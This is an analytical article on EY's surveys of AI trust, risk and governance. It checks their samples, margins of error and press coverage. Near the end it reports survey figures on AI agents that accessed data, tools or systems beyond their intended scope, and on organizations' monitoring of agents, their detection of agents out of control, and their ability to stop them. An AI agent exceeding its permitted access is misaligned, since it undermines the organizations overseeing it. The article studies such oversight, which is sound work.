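# EY's surveys on AI trust, risk and regulation: what executives, employees and the public say

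## Who EY surveys about AI, and how to read the results

EY is a network of firms that sell accounting, consulting, tax and strategy services under the Ernst & Young name in more than 150 countries. It is one of the "Big Four", along with Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, which audit most of the world's large listed companies. Each EY firm is a separate legal entity, and the British company at the head of the network, Ernst & Young Global Limited, serves no clients itself. Between 2023 and 2026, the global organization and its American firm, Ernst & Young LLP (EY US), ran a series of surveys asking executives, employees and the public how they use artificial intelligence (AI), how much they trust it and what rules they want for it. Journalists and consultants often repeat the results.

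### What EY sells

EY sells services to solve the problems that many of these surveys describe. EY's *G-Cloud 15 Service Definition Document AI Assurance* (2026) sets out what it offers British public-sector buyers under the heading "responsible AI", its name for a set of principles (accountability, compliance, security, fairness and others) and the practices meant to uphold them. EY offers to list a client's AI systems, rank them by risk, write governance policies and test models. A client can start with a "readiness assessment", which scores it in six categories, including AI strategy, staff training and third-party risk, and then get a list of next steps and a roadmap tied to the European Union's AI Act.

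EY US sells related work to finance departments. Its assurance page advises them to put controls on their AI systems and keep records that an outside reviewer can check. A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Assurance is an independent review that reports whether a system or process meets stated criteria. The page names as leaders Richard Jackson and John McLain, who also wrote EY's article on its September 2026 survey of AI governance, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (2026). Two weeks after that survey came out, Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues (2026), including Jackson, urged companies in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* to build trust through governance, controls and independent assurance.

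This interest can shape a survey before anyone answers it, because EY chooses the questions. For example, two questions in its 2026 surveys concern a kind of service it sells. In its survey of the public, *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), EY asked whether people would trust AI more if an independent group reviewed it for safety and fairness, and 67% agreed. In its September 2026 survey, it asked companies about their assurance reviews. In the blog post *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, Sydney consultant Neely (2026) highlighted that 92% of companies that had held such reviews had found problems.

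EY also chooses the headlines for its survey releases, and they have been very similar. It titled the release on its first survey of executives about responsible AI *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025). (The C-suite is a company's top officers, such as the chief executive and the finance, technology and risk chiefs.) Nine months later, EY published *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), and in September EY (2026) announced that "autonomous AI implementation outpaces oversight".

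None of this proves the data wrong. Companies may well adopt AI faster than they learn to govern it, and EY also publishes figures that do little to help its sales. EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) reports that the average company had put in place seven of the ten governance measures on EY's list. Grant Thornton, a smaller audit and advisory group, ran a similar survey and found that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. This result only weakly supports EY's findings, because Grant Thornton has a similar commercial interest. It makes sense to check the wording and arithmetic behind each figure.

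### The surveys

The largest samples are of the public. The first AI Sentiment Index (EY, 2025) surveyed people in several countries about their use of AI and attitudes to it, and EY repeated it in 2026 with more countries. For its Responsible AI Pulse, EY surveyed C-suite leaders twice in 2025. EY US polled American employees about their anxiety over AI in 2023, and Crowdfund Insider's *Workers are Eager to Adopt Agentic AI but Concerns Remain* (2025) reports a later EY US survey of workers. Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* reports one edition of the CEO Outlook, a survey of chief executives by EY's strategy business, EY-Parthenon.

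Three surveys from 2026 deal largely with AI that works with little or no human involvement, including AI agents, which take actions such as making a purchase or approving a payment rather than only giving answers. The details of the two latest come from EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). The last survey of executives in the table, the EY US AI Pulse, is instead mainly about what AI costs and what it returns, as described in EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026).

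| Survey | Publisher | Fieldwork | Respondents | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sentiment Index 2025 | EY global | December 2024–January 2025 | Adults in 15 countries | 15,060 |
| Responsible AI Pulse, first wave | EY global | March–April 2025 | C-suite leaders at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 21 countries | 975 |
| Responsible AI Pulse, second wave | EY global | July–August 2025 | As in the first wave | 975 |
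| Agentic AI Workplace Survey | EY US | August–September 2025 | US desk workers at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | 1,148 |
| Technology Pulse Poll | EY US | January–February 2026 | Directors and above at US technology companies with 5,000 or more employees | 500 |
| AI Sentiment survey 2026 | EY global | March 2026 | Adults in 23 markets | 18,152 |
| EY US AI Pulse Survey, fifth wave | EY US | Released July 2026 | US senior vice presidents and above | About 500 |
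| AI Risk and Governance Survey | EY US | Released September 2026 | Senior AI decision-makers at US listed companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | 202 |
| Trust in Agentic AI | EY global, with Oxford Economics | Released December 2026 | Senior business and government leaders | 1,754 |
| CEO Outlook (one edition) | EY-Parthenon | Recurring | Chief executives in 21 countries | 1,200 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. In the release on the second Responsible AI Pulse, EY dated the research to August and September in the text but to July and August in the method note, and it counted 11 executive roles in one place and 10 in the other. EY's *Australia ranks equal lowest on global AI sentiment as use rises* (2026) dates the 2026 survey of the public to March, but EY published the global results on 26 March. These slips don't change any finding, but they suggest that nobody checked the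 method notes closely.

The surveys' names are also easy to confuse. The Responsible AI Pulse is global and covers principles, controls and risks. The EY US AI Pulse Survey covers about 500 senior American leaders twice a year. KPMG (2026) also has an AI Pulse, a quarterly survey that reached 204 US leaders in its second-quarter edition. The fifth wave of EY's US survey, published in July 2026, dealt mostly with the price of tokens, the small units of text by which AI providers bill their customers. TechInformed reported that more than 80% of leaders at organizations investing in AI said their organizations were concerned about token costs, while only about 65% said they monitored use and had clear spending limits. Even so, according to CIO Dive, more businesses were widening their planned use of AI (37%) than narrowing it (15%).

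### How to read the percentages

Nearly every figure in these surveys comes from respondents describing their own behavior or company, and nobody checks their answers against what the company does. Such answers can vary widely between surveys. Frontier Enterprise's *90% of leaders eye agentic AI, only half understand the risks* compared the first Responsible AI Pulse with an EY study from November 2024. In the Pulse, 99% of executives said their organizations had integrated AI across most or all initiatives or were in the process of doing so. In the earlier study, only 49% reported that they had fully integrated AI or selectively rolled it out in critical workflows, and 51% were still at the pilot or proof-of-concept stage. The two surveys asked different questions a few months apart, and the earlier one included operations directors and product heads as well as top officers. EY's *How responsible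 AI can unlock your competitive edge* suggested that the 31% of executives who reported "fully integrated and scaled" AI might not grasp what full integration involves.

Commercial online surveys usually draw on panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. The researchers then set quotas for how many respondents they want of each age, gender or region, and accept people until each quota is full. For its surveys of the public, EY used census data to set quotas on age, gender and location. It calls this method "random stratified sampling", but a stratified random sample is drawn by chance from a list of the population, and EY mentions no such list. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) instead used an American panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every US adult has some chance of selection.

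Quotas can make a sample match a country's population on age, but the sample may still differ from the population in its attitude to technology. Online surveys reach only people who use the internet, and EY says its results for India, China, Brazil and Japan represent internet users, not the whole population. For executives, there is no census to match a sample against. EY also limited the Responsible AI Pulse to leaders with some responsibility for AI in their organization, who know more about the subject than their colleagues and may be more inclined to think it is going well.

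Weighting means counting some answers more heavily than others to correct the make-up of a sample. EY weights its surveys of the public so that every country counts equally. The 2026 survey had 1,019 respondents in Australia and, according to EY (2026), 502 in Singapore, so one Singaporean's answer counts about twice as much as one Australian's. A "global" figure is therefore an average of country results, in which New Zealand, with some five million people, counts as much as India, with about 1.4 billion.

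The margin of error is the range within which a random sample's result should differ from the true value by chance alone, usually at 95% confidence. For a percentage the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share giving a certain answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. In a large random sample, about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The margin is widest when p is 50%, which is why pollsters usually quote it for that case:

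- For n = 1,000, √(0.25/1,000) is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points.
- For n = 202, √(0.25/202) is 0.0352, and 1.96 times that is 0.069, or about 7 points.

A result of 50% among the 202 decision-makers in the September 2026 survey means the true share among all such decision-makers could be anywhere from 43% to 57%, even if EY had chosen the sample at random. Halving this margin of error would take four times as many respondents.

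The margin of error for a subgroup is calculated the same way, using the number of respondents in that subgroup. Outsourcing Today's *AI investments surge, but agentic AI understanding and adoption lag behind* includes the method note for the third EY US AI Pulse, which had 500 respondents and a stated margin of 4 points. EY US recruited 50 people from each of ten industries, so the margin for a single industry is about 14 points.

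The smallest subgroup to have made the news is Singapore's in the first Responsible AI Pulse, which consisted of 30 executives. Frontier Enterprise reported that 53% of them, or 16 people, had moderate to strong controls against threats such as unauthorized access, corruption or theft, compared with 71% globally. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47/30), or about 18 points, which gives a range of 35% to 71%. The gap with the global figure is also 18 points, so it is at the edge of what chance could produce. Five more executives answering yes would have nearly closed it. The same article also compared investment in governance frameworks (43% in Singapore, 50% globally), where the gap amounts to two people. With 21 countries and dozens of questions, a few striking national gaps will be due to chance alone.

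Even these margins are too small, because the formula covers only chance error from random sampling. It leaves out differences between people who join panels and people who don't, misunderstood questions, and answers people give to make themselves look good. A bigger sample doesn't fix these errors. For the 18,152 people in the 2026 survey, the formula gives a margin of 0.7 points, but if the panels had 5 points too many AI users, the figure for AI use would still be 5 points too high. Uneven weights add some further chance error. EY US reports margins of error for its online polls as though they were random samples, so those margins are best read as minimums.

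When EY says one group is a certain percentage "more likely" than another to give an answer, readers can't work out the gap in percentage points unless they also have one of the groups' shares. In the second Responsible AI Pulse, EY gave shares of 21% and 31% for two groups. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the second group could also be correctly described as 48% more likely to give that answer, because 31 is 1.48 times 21. Elsewhere in the same release, EY wrote that companies with real-time monitoring of their AI were "34% more likely" to report improved revenue growth, but gave neither share. If 20% of the companies without monitoring reported improved growth, the share for companies with it would be about 27%, a gap of 7 points. If 50% did, the share for companies with monitoring would be 67%, a gap of 17 points.

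### From press release to news story

EY usually publishes its results first in a global press release, sometimes timed for an event. It presented the first Responsible AI Pulse at its entrepreneur awards in Monaco in June 2025 and the second at an AI conference in Amsterdam that October. EY's national firms then publish their own versions, sometimes months later. EY in Romania issued the June release on 13 August. The national versions often add local figures, which can come from small samples, such as 30 people in Singapore.

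EY can publish several releases from one survey. It based three on its 2026 survey of the public: the global announcement in March, *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) in April, and the Australian version in May. Readers could mistake these for separate studies that confirm one another.

EY publishes longer articles alongside the releases, and these end in advice. The article on the first Pulse closes with three actions for executives and the line "Explore how EY can help you with AI". The second article, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, also ends with three actions, followed by a link to an EY piece on AI assessments. The Australian release recommends "transparent policies and assurance". In all three, the survey answers and EY's advice to companies appear within a few paragraphs of each other.

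Some trade sites reprint EY's text. Outsourcing Today, a Romanian site, ran the Singapore version of the second Pulse as *Organizations advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*. Others quickly write their own accounts. EconoTimes published its story on the December 2026 survey within half an hour of EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), and warned that the link between controls and savings did not show that one caused the other.

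Details can change when survey results are retold. The September 2026 survey covered companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, but Neely's post described them as companies "valued above a billion dollars", which is a different group. On the day of the second Pulse, Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) put the companies' combined losses at $4.4 billion. EY reported an average loss of $4.4 million per company and a total of $4.3 billion.

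## Are executives less worried about AI than consumers?

In June 2025, EY released the first wave of its Responsible AI Pulse and announced that consumers were "on average more than twice as worried" as executives across a range of AI-related concerns. The Pulse surveyed only executives, so the claim compares its results with those of a separate consumer survey. The executives were 975 C-suite leaders in 21 countries, who were chief executives or heads of finance, human resources, information, technology, marketing or risk.

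The consumer figures come from EY's first AI Sentiment Index, a survey of 15,060 adults in 15 countries published earlier that year as *How a license to lead can transform human potential* (2025).

| | Consumers | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Worry that organizations fail to hold themselves accountable for negative AI use | 58% | 23% |
| Worry that organizations don't comply with AI policies and regulations | 52% | 23% |
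| Average concern about responsible AI principles | 53% | 38% of CEOs, 23–28% in other roles |
| See value in using AI to automate routine tasks | 63% | 57% |
| See value in using AI to simplify tasks that need technical or academic training | 67% | 59% |

Consumers were 2.5 times as likely as executives to worry about accountability, but the ratio between the two groups' averages is smaller. If the seven roles had equal numbers of respondents, executives would average between 26% and 29%, and the consumers' 53% would be 1.8 to 2.0 times as high. For the principles, "about twice" is therefore more accurate than "more than twice". EY's claim also covered harms to society, but its release gives no figures for those.

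Consumers were much more worried than executives about AI-generated misinformation, manipulation and effects on vulnerable people. The two groups agreed most about job losses, which EY wrote that neither considered much of a concern. That is hard to reconcile with EY India's *CXOs need to do more to build customer trust* (2025), which reports that 56% of Indian consumers feared significant job losses. It also reports that 68% worried that people would take false AI-generated information seriously, and 61% that AI could escape human control. EY India compared these three figures with a single figure for executives, 27% of whom "share these concerns". It didn't explain how it combined the three concerns into one figure, or say how many Indian executives responded. If the 975 executives were split evenly across the 21 countries, there would be about 46 per country, with a margin of error of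 about 13 points.

### Do the two surveys measure the same thing?

The consumers agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I worry AI may become uncontrollable without human oversight". Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises the figures for this type of question. The June release doesn't include the question that EY put to executives. If EY asked them to rate their concern on a scale and counted only the highest ratings, the difference in format would account for part of the gap. It is also unclear whether the executives were judging companies in general or their own.

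The surveys also covered different sets of countries. Singapore, for example, was in the Pulse but not in the first AI Sentiment Index. This difference probably explains only a small part of the 35-point gap between consumers and executives on accountability. In a country breakdown that EY (2025) published in Germany, the share of people worried about AI becoming uncontrollable ranged from 53% in Japan to 76% in France, with an average of 67%. Even if every executive had come from Japan, the choice of country would explain only about 14 points on that question.

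A bigger problem is that EY compared a cross-section of adults with senior managers, who have reasons to think well of their own work on AI and probably use it more than most people. In the consumer survey, people who were comfortable with AI had used an average of 15 AI applications in the past six months, compared with three among those who were uncomfortable. Differences in AI use, rather than in jobs, may therefore explain some of the gap between executives and consumers. EY could test this by comparing the executives only with consumers of similar age, education and AI use, but its release and article contain no such comparison.

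EY also reported that 63% of executives thought they were well aligned with consumers, and called this confidence "misplaced". But EY described the question as being about consumers' "perceptions and use of AI", which is much broader than their worries. Executives and consumers were only 6 to 8 points apart on the usefulness of AI, so an executive who had usefulness in mind would have been about right.

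Executives who work with AI every day are quite likely to be less worried about it than the average adult, and a gap of about 30 points is too large for sampling error to explain. But the exact two-to-one ratio depends on questions and samples that may not be comparable.

### Are chief executives different?

The comparison between roles is sounder, because everyone in it took the same survey. EY reported that CEOs were more worried than their colleagues and less likely to say that their company had strong controls. It didn't say how many CEOs answered, but an equal split of 975 people among seven roles would give about 139. The gap between two groups that chance alone could produce, at 95% confidence, is:

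1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. The results for CEOs are:

- **Average concern, CEOs against the least worried role (38% and 23%).** Chance could produce a gap of about 11 points. The actual gap is 15, so it is probably real.
- **Average concern, CEOs against the next most worried role (38% and 28%).** Chance could again produce about 11 points, and the actual gap is 10. This one is borderline.
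- **Strong controls for fairness and bias, CEOs against the rest (18% and 33%).** With about 836 people in the second group, chance could produce a gap of about 7 points. The actual gap is 15.
- **AI systems that adhere to regulations, CEOs against the rest (14% and 29%).** The actual gap is again 15 points, and chance could produce about 6 or 7.

The test is somewhat strict for the first two, because an average over several questions varies less by chance than a single answer does. CEOs as a group seem more cautious. The other six roles are at most 5 points apart, which could easily be chance, so these results don't support ranking finance chiefs against marketing chiefs.

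### Two explanations for the gap

EY suggested that executives may worry less because they know too little about the risks, or because companies have good safeguards but have failed to tell the public about them. Under the second explanation, consumers would be the ones misjudging the risks.

Some of the data fit the first explanation. Only 56% of executives were familiar with the risks of AI agents, although 76% of companies were using agents or planned to within a year. According to EY, chief information and technology officers knew the most about new AI technologies and their risks, but their average concern was still between 23% and 28%, like that of the finance and marketing chiefs. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, the technology chiefs should have been more worried than their colleagues.

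EY also found that 71% of executives at companies that had fully integrated AI believed they were well aligned with consumers, compared with 51% at companies still integrating it. Executives at the companies still integrating AI were also more worried about privacy, security and reliability. EY pointed out that the fully integrated companies might have better safeguards, or their executives might not understand AI well enough to see what could go wrong. The survey answers would look the same in either case, so finding out which is true would require inspecting the safeguards or counting the failures at these companies, rather than relying on what executives report.

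### "Only a third of companies"

The first bullet point of the June release reads "Only a third of companies have responsible controls for current AI models". In the text below it, EY explained that a third of companies had the protocols to meet "all the facets" of its responsible AI framework. Further down, it reported that organizations had strong controls in three out of nine facets on average. These are different claims, as an example with three companies shows:

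- One company has strong controls in all nine areas and the other two have none. The average is three areas, and a third of the companies have everything covered.
- Each company has strong controls in three areas. The average is again three, but no company has everything covered.

EY's two statements can both be true only if a third of companies had strong controls in all nine areas and the rest had none, because that third alone would bring the average to three. This is very unlikely, and another figure in the release seems to rule it out. Only 14% of CEOs and 29% of their colleagues believed their AI systems adhered to regulations, or about 27% overall if each role had the same number of respondents. If that figure refers to the compliance area, no more than about 27% of companies could have had strong controls in all nine. EY probably mistook a third of the areas for a third of the companies.

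A month later, EY in Singapore issued its own version, reporting that "only half of executives" had responsible controls. The nearest figure in that release is 53%, the share of Singapore's 30 respondents with moderate to strong security controls (71% globally). The same survey can therefore support claims of "a third", "half" or "most", depending on the area, the country and whether moderate controls count.

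### How the press reported the gap

Journalists mostly accepted EY's account. Brown and Walsh (2025), in *C-suite overconfidence in AI could prove bad for business, says survey*, wrote about the gap for Euronews and interviewed Jad Shimaly, an EY managing partner, but nobody outside the firm. Shimaly told them that one in five CEOs thought they had AI risk under control, compared with a third of other top executives. The closest figures in EY's release, 18% and 33%, cover only fairness and bias, which is one kind of AI risk.

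Hungarian Conservative's *EY Study Reveals Deep Divide Between Executives and Users on AI Trust* describes a study "based on interviews with 975 top executives" and then reports what users think, without mentioning that the users took part in a different survey. Brown and Walsh also leave this out. In India, Deccan Chronicle's *CXOs Need To Do More To Build Customer Trust* repeats EY India's press release almost word for word and gives the newspaper as the source. BusinessWorld's *Suits The C-Suite*, one of the fuller accounts, names both surveys and their sample sizes. Its author is a principal at SGV & Co., EY's member firm in the Philippines.

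### How EY scores public sentiment

The AI Sentiment Index is also a score from 0 to 100. EY calculates it from four equally weighted answers: how comfortable people are with AI in their daily lives, how they think it is affecting them personally, how they think it is affecting their country, and how excited they are about its future. EY classes scores up to 25 as uncomfortable, 26 to 74 as neutral and 75 or more as comfortable.

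EY describes the score as a measure of comfort, though comfort is only one of its four parts. Someone whose answers convert to 20 for comfort, 70 for each of the two effects and 100 for excitement would score (20 + 70 + 70 + 100)/4 = 65, the same as someone at 65 on everything. The score doesn't cover worry, trust or regulation, so people can have a high score and still want strict rules. The "tech champions", one of EY's six types of respondent, use AI often, expect long-term benefits from it and also favor regulating it.

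In the first edition, the global score was 68. India and China scored highest, at 88, and France scored lowest, at 51. A few scores are uncertain. New Zealand's is 53 in EY's chart but 52 in its text. South Korea's is 86 in the chart, but FM magazine's *AI concerns are more complex than technology replacing people* gives 79.

### The 2026 edition

For the second edition, EY used the same method but surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets. The global score was 66, and Australia tied for last with 52. EY in Australia called this a gap between use and trust, although the score doesn't measure trust.

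The fall from 68 to 66 doesn't mean that people had become less positive. EY kept the original 15 countries and added Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, Norway and Singapore. Five of these eight are in Europe, where no country scored above 60 in 2025. If none of the original countries had changed at all, the global score would still have dropped to 66 as long as the newcomers averaged about 62. Comparing the same country in both years avoids this problem. Australia went from 54 to 52, but with about 1,000 respondents each time, a change of 2 points could easily be chance. (This assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, since EY doesn't publish the spread.)

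The same caution applies to AI use, which 82% of respondents reported in the first edition and 84% in the second. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) nonetheless concluded that adoption was "outpacing confidence". Two small changes in global averages are weak evidence for a trend, and the second edition included eight new markets. EY also wrote that people's concerns were not slowing adoption. The survey can't establish this, because it doesn't show how much people would use AI if they worried less, and in the first edition people who were uncomfortable with AI used far fewer applications.

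In the 2026 survey, 16% of respondents said that in the past six months they had used AI that acts without human intervention. For example, 10% had used an AI agent to buy products, 11% had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks, and 9% had ridden in a self-driving car or taxi. The last figure seems high for an average of 23 markets, and some respondents may have counted driver-assistance features in ordinary cars.

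EY named eight markets, including India, Brazil and South Korea, "Pioneers" for their high AI use, high use of autonomous AI and positive sentiment. In these markets, 94% of people used AI and 24% had used autonomous AI. They lead on both measures because EY selected them that way.

### What the public wants

About six in ten respondents in 2026 worried that organizations would not hold themselves accountable for AI use with negative consequences, and 55% worried that organizations would break regulations or their own AI policies. The shares were similar in the first edition, at 58% and 52%. Larger shares in 2026 worried that they would no longer be able to tell what was real (73%) and that someone would hack AI systems (66%).

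EY found that 75% of respondents wanted stronger rules for how organizations can use AI, the same share wanted age limits, and 85% wanted parental controls. In Australia, where the sentiment score was low, 81% wanted stronger rules. People who like AI and people who distrust it seem to agree on the need for stronger rules. But the question about rules didn't include any costs or specific laws, so support for a particular law could be lower.

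The 67% who would trust AI more after a review by "an independent group" could have been thinking of a government regulator, a university, a charity or an auditing firm. Their answers don't show whether they would trust a review paid for by the company being reviewed.

EY's report appears to contradict itself about trust in companies. According to the text, less than half of people trust governments or companies to protect the personal data in their AI systems, but in the chart on the next page, 48% trust governments and 57% trust companies. Either the text or the chart is wrong about companies, unless the text refers to people who trust both. The report doesn't include enough information to tell which.

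For Britain, EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports 43% trust in companies to manage AI-related data and 41% trust in governments. It also reports that skepticism is often highest among the people who use AI most. This is consistent with the earlier finding that frequent users are more comfortable with AI, since people can like a tool but distrust the organizations behind it. The British release gives the 2026 survey's size as 15,000 people in 15 countries, the same as the first edition. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* repeated several of the British results.

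Polling that EY had no part in also found low trust alongside growing use. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) used monthly surveys in which the polling company Morning Consult asks consumers about thousands of brands. AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories, after adjusting for how well known each one was. Trust in the industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined, while the share of people who said they used AI kept rising. The monthly surveys are better evidence of a trend than EY's two editions. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) also reported early signs of growing public anxiety. Morning Consult's tracker covers only consumers, so it supports EY's picture of a wary public but can't confirm that executives worry less.

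## What companies report about AI losses, controls and agents

The second wave of the Responsible AI Pulse, from the summer of 2025, focused more on what AI had cost and earned companies than on executives' worries. Of the 975 executives surveyed, 99% told EY (2025) that their company had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. The most common problems were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Reuters put the losses in its headline, while EY's was about the benefits of governance.

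### How much did companies lose?

EY's release doesn't explain how it asked about losses or calculated the average, which it described as conservative. The executives probably picked from ranges, because EY sorts companies into those that lost $1 million or less, more than $1 million and more than $10 million. Calculating an average from ranges requires assigning a value to each, such as its midpoint or lower limit, and a range like "more than $10 million" has no midpoint. "Conservative" may mean that EY used low values. The $4.3 billion total is just the average multiplied by 975, so it isn't separate evidence.

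A few very large losses can pull the average well above what a typical company lost. If 36 out of 100 companies lost $0.5 million each, 50 lost $2 million and 14 lost $23 million, the average would be $4.4 million and 64% would have lost more than $1 million, both as in EY's survey, but the median loss would be only $2 million. All the companies in the sample had annual revenue above $1 billion, so a $4.4 million loss would be less than 0.5% of revenue.

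EY also gave no time period, so the losses could cover one year or all the years since a company started using AI. Many executives were probably guessing, because companies don't normally record "AI losses" in their accounts and it is hard to put a price on something like a missed sustainability goal. Only about ten of the 975 reported no loss, which suggests that EY's definition was broad enough to include almost any problem with AI.

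### Do executives know which controls to use?

EY asked the executives to match the appropriate controls to five AI risks. In the release, EY wrote that "on average" only 12% answered correctly, which could mean 12% on each question. In its longer article, it wrote that 12% got all five right, which is much less alarming. If the questions were equally hard and the answers independent, someone with a 65% chance of getting each question right would get all five right about 12% of the time (0.65⁵ = 0.116). EY decided which answers were correct, and neither text includes the questions, so readers can't judge how clear-cut they were.

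Chief information and technology officers did best, with about a quarter getting all five answers right, compared with 6% of chief executives and 3% of marketing chiefs. EY drew attention to chief risk officers, who scored "slightly below average" at 11%. But if each role had the same number of respondents, about 90 risk officers took part, and one more with all five right would have brought them up to the average. The difference between technology and marketing chiefs is much too large to be chance.

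EY says this lack of awareness "has consequences", citing the finding that companies with losses above $10 million had on average 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less. These figures count companies' controls and don't measure what their executives know. Controls may well prevent losses, but a company that has just lost $10 million may also judge its controls more harshly.

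### Does governance pay?

EY's main claim was that companies with better AI governance benefit more from AI. 54% of executives reported that AI had improved revenue growth, and 48% that it had improved cost savings. Executives at companies with real-time monitoring of AI were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings.

EY left out the separate shares for companies with and without real-time monitoring, but the overall results can be used to estimate them. If 60% of companies had monitoring, then about 60% of those with it and 45% of those without it must have reported better revenue growth to give the overall share of 54%. For cost savings, the shares would be about 57% and 35%. These estimates change by at most five points if anywhere from half to 80% of companies had monitoring, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

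The survey figures still don't show that monitoring improves results. In a made-up example of 1,000 companies, half are well run, and 72% of those report better revenue growth, compared with 36% of the rest. Monitoring has no effect on either rate, but well-run companies are more likely to have it. Companies with monitoring would therefore report better growth more often than companies without it.

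| Hypothetical companies | With monitoring | Of these, report better growth | Without monitoring | Of these, report better growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 400 | 288 (72%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |
| Less well run | 200 | 72 (36%) | 300 | 108 (36%) |
| All | 600 | 360 (60%) | 400 | 180 (45%) |

This reproduces EY's result almost exactly, including the overall share of 54%. Company size could have the same effect as good management, because larger companies can more easily afford both monitoring and the work of making AI profitable. The same executive also answered both questions, and an executive proud of their company's AI work may be more inclined to report both good monitoring and good results.

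EY asked about ten governance measures and at least five business results. Its release gives percentages for two of the at least 50 possible pairs. If EY picked the strongest pairs, the link between governance in general and business results is weaker than those two suggest.

In the release, EY wrote only that responsible AI was "correlated" with better performance, but in the article it called responsible AI "a performance lever" and wrote that "the latest data proves it". A single survey can't prove that responsible AI improves performance. EY would need to follow the same companies before and after they introduced monitoring, or find companies that introduced it in some divisions first and compare those divisions with the rest.

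Governance also has drawbacks, and EY's release doesn't mention any. *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. Respondents needed only one such initiative to be counted, and some of the delays may have been justified. Researchers would still have to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits to find out whether governance is worthwhile.

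### Policies and blind spots at US companies

EY US surveyed 202 decision-makers for its AI Risk and Governance Survey. According to Neely, 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorized AI agents in their systems. EconoTimes reported that 91% used agentic AI, which Neely says includes pilots. Of the companies using it, 49% hadn't tailored their governance framework to agents, and 85% had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement.

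The survey had too few respondents to be more precise than "about a quarter" and "about half." The 26% is about 53 people, with a margin of error of 6 points, and the 49% is about 90 people, with a margin of 7 points.

The 26% may also be too low, since a company that can't see unauthorized agents may not realize it. In the second Responsible AI Pulse, two-thirds of companies said they let employees build or deploy their own AI agents in some form, and about half of those didn't have a high level of visibility into it. Only 12% of the companies that banned the practice said they lacked visibility. Some of the others may be overconfident, because a ban gives employees a reason to hide their agents.

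In the September survey, 47% of respondents also said they knew of a case in which their organization had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. The trade publication Compliance Week led with this finding in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026). The headline attributes this to staff, but the question was about the organization, and in some companies managers may have skipped the process. By Neely's account, a case counted if it had happened "at some point", so companies that did it once count the same as those that do it every month.

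Thirty-six percent reported an AI incident with material negative effects, far fewer than the 99% that reported financial losses in the Pulse. The companies in both surveys were large, so the difference probably comes mostly from the wording, since "material" excludes small losses.

The finding most useful to EY's business is that 92% of companies that held assurance reviews found problems. Neely's post doesn't give the number of companies that held reviews or describe how serious the problems were. If only 50 did, the margin of error would be about 8 points. A high share is also unsurprising, because reviewers look for problems and most complex systems have some. Companies may also choose their riskiest systems for review.

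The more important question is whether reviewers find serious problems that a company's own staff would have missed. Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions, which suggests some of the problems mattered. But without a comparison with internal checks, the 92% is weak evidence for buying a review from an outside firm such as EY.

### What companies let AI agents do

EY ran its Trust in Agentic AI survey with the research firm Oxford Economics between 17 July and 19 August 2026. The fullest account is GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026). The 1,754 respondents were 1,606 C-suite executives and 148 senior government officials in 25 countries. All worked at organizations that already used AI agents, so the survey can't show how common agents are. The organizations had annual revenues or budgets of at least $250 million, or at least $1 billion in large markets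 such as the US and Japan.

Most organizations (83%) used agents for internal tasks such as finding information and summarizing documents, and 60% used them to deal with customers. In 41%, agents could make or approve important business decisions, for example in hiring or procurement. Fewer let agents start financial transactions (21%) or sign contracts (19%).

Nearly all organizations (99%) reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past 12 months that required someone to step in or fix something. EY didn't measure severity, and it counted incorrect actions that were blocked before they had any effect. A third of organizations (33%) reported that an agent had accessed data, tools or systems beyond its intended scope, or had tried to. Of the 1,204 organizations that reported incorrect actions, 37% said at least one had taken effect and needed correcting. That is about 445 organizations,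 or a quarter of the whole sample. This figure is more informative than the 99%, although it leaves out other kinds of harm, such as exposed data.

### The "agentic chain of control"

Only 6% of organizations had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control". An organization has to meet three conditions:

- It continuously monitors most or all of its agents and can produce a log of what each one did. 26% of organizations met this condition.
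- It can also detect an agent that is out of control before there is any financial or operational damage. 11% met both conditions.
- It also has a set procedure for stopping and reversing incorrect actions. 6%, or 105 organizations, met all three.

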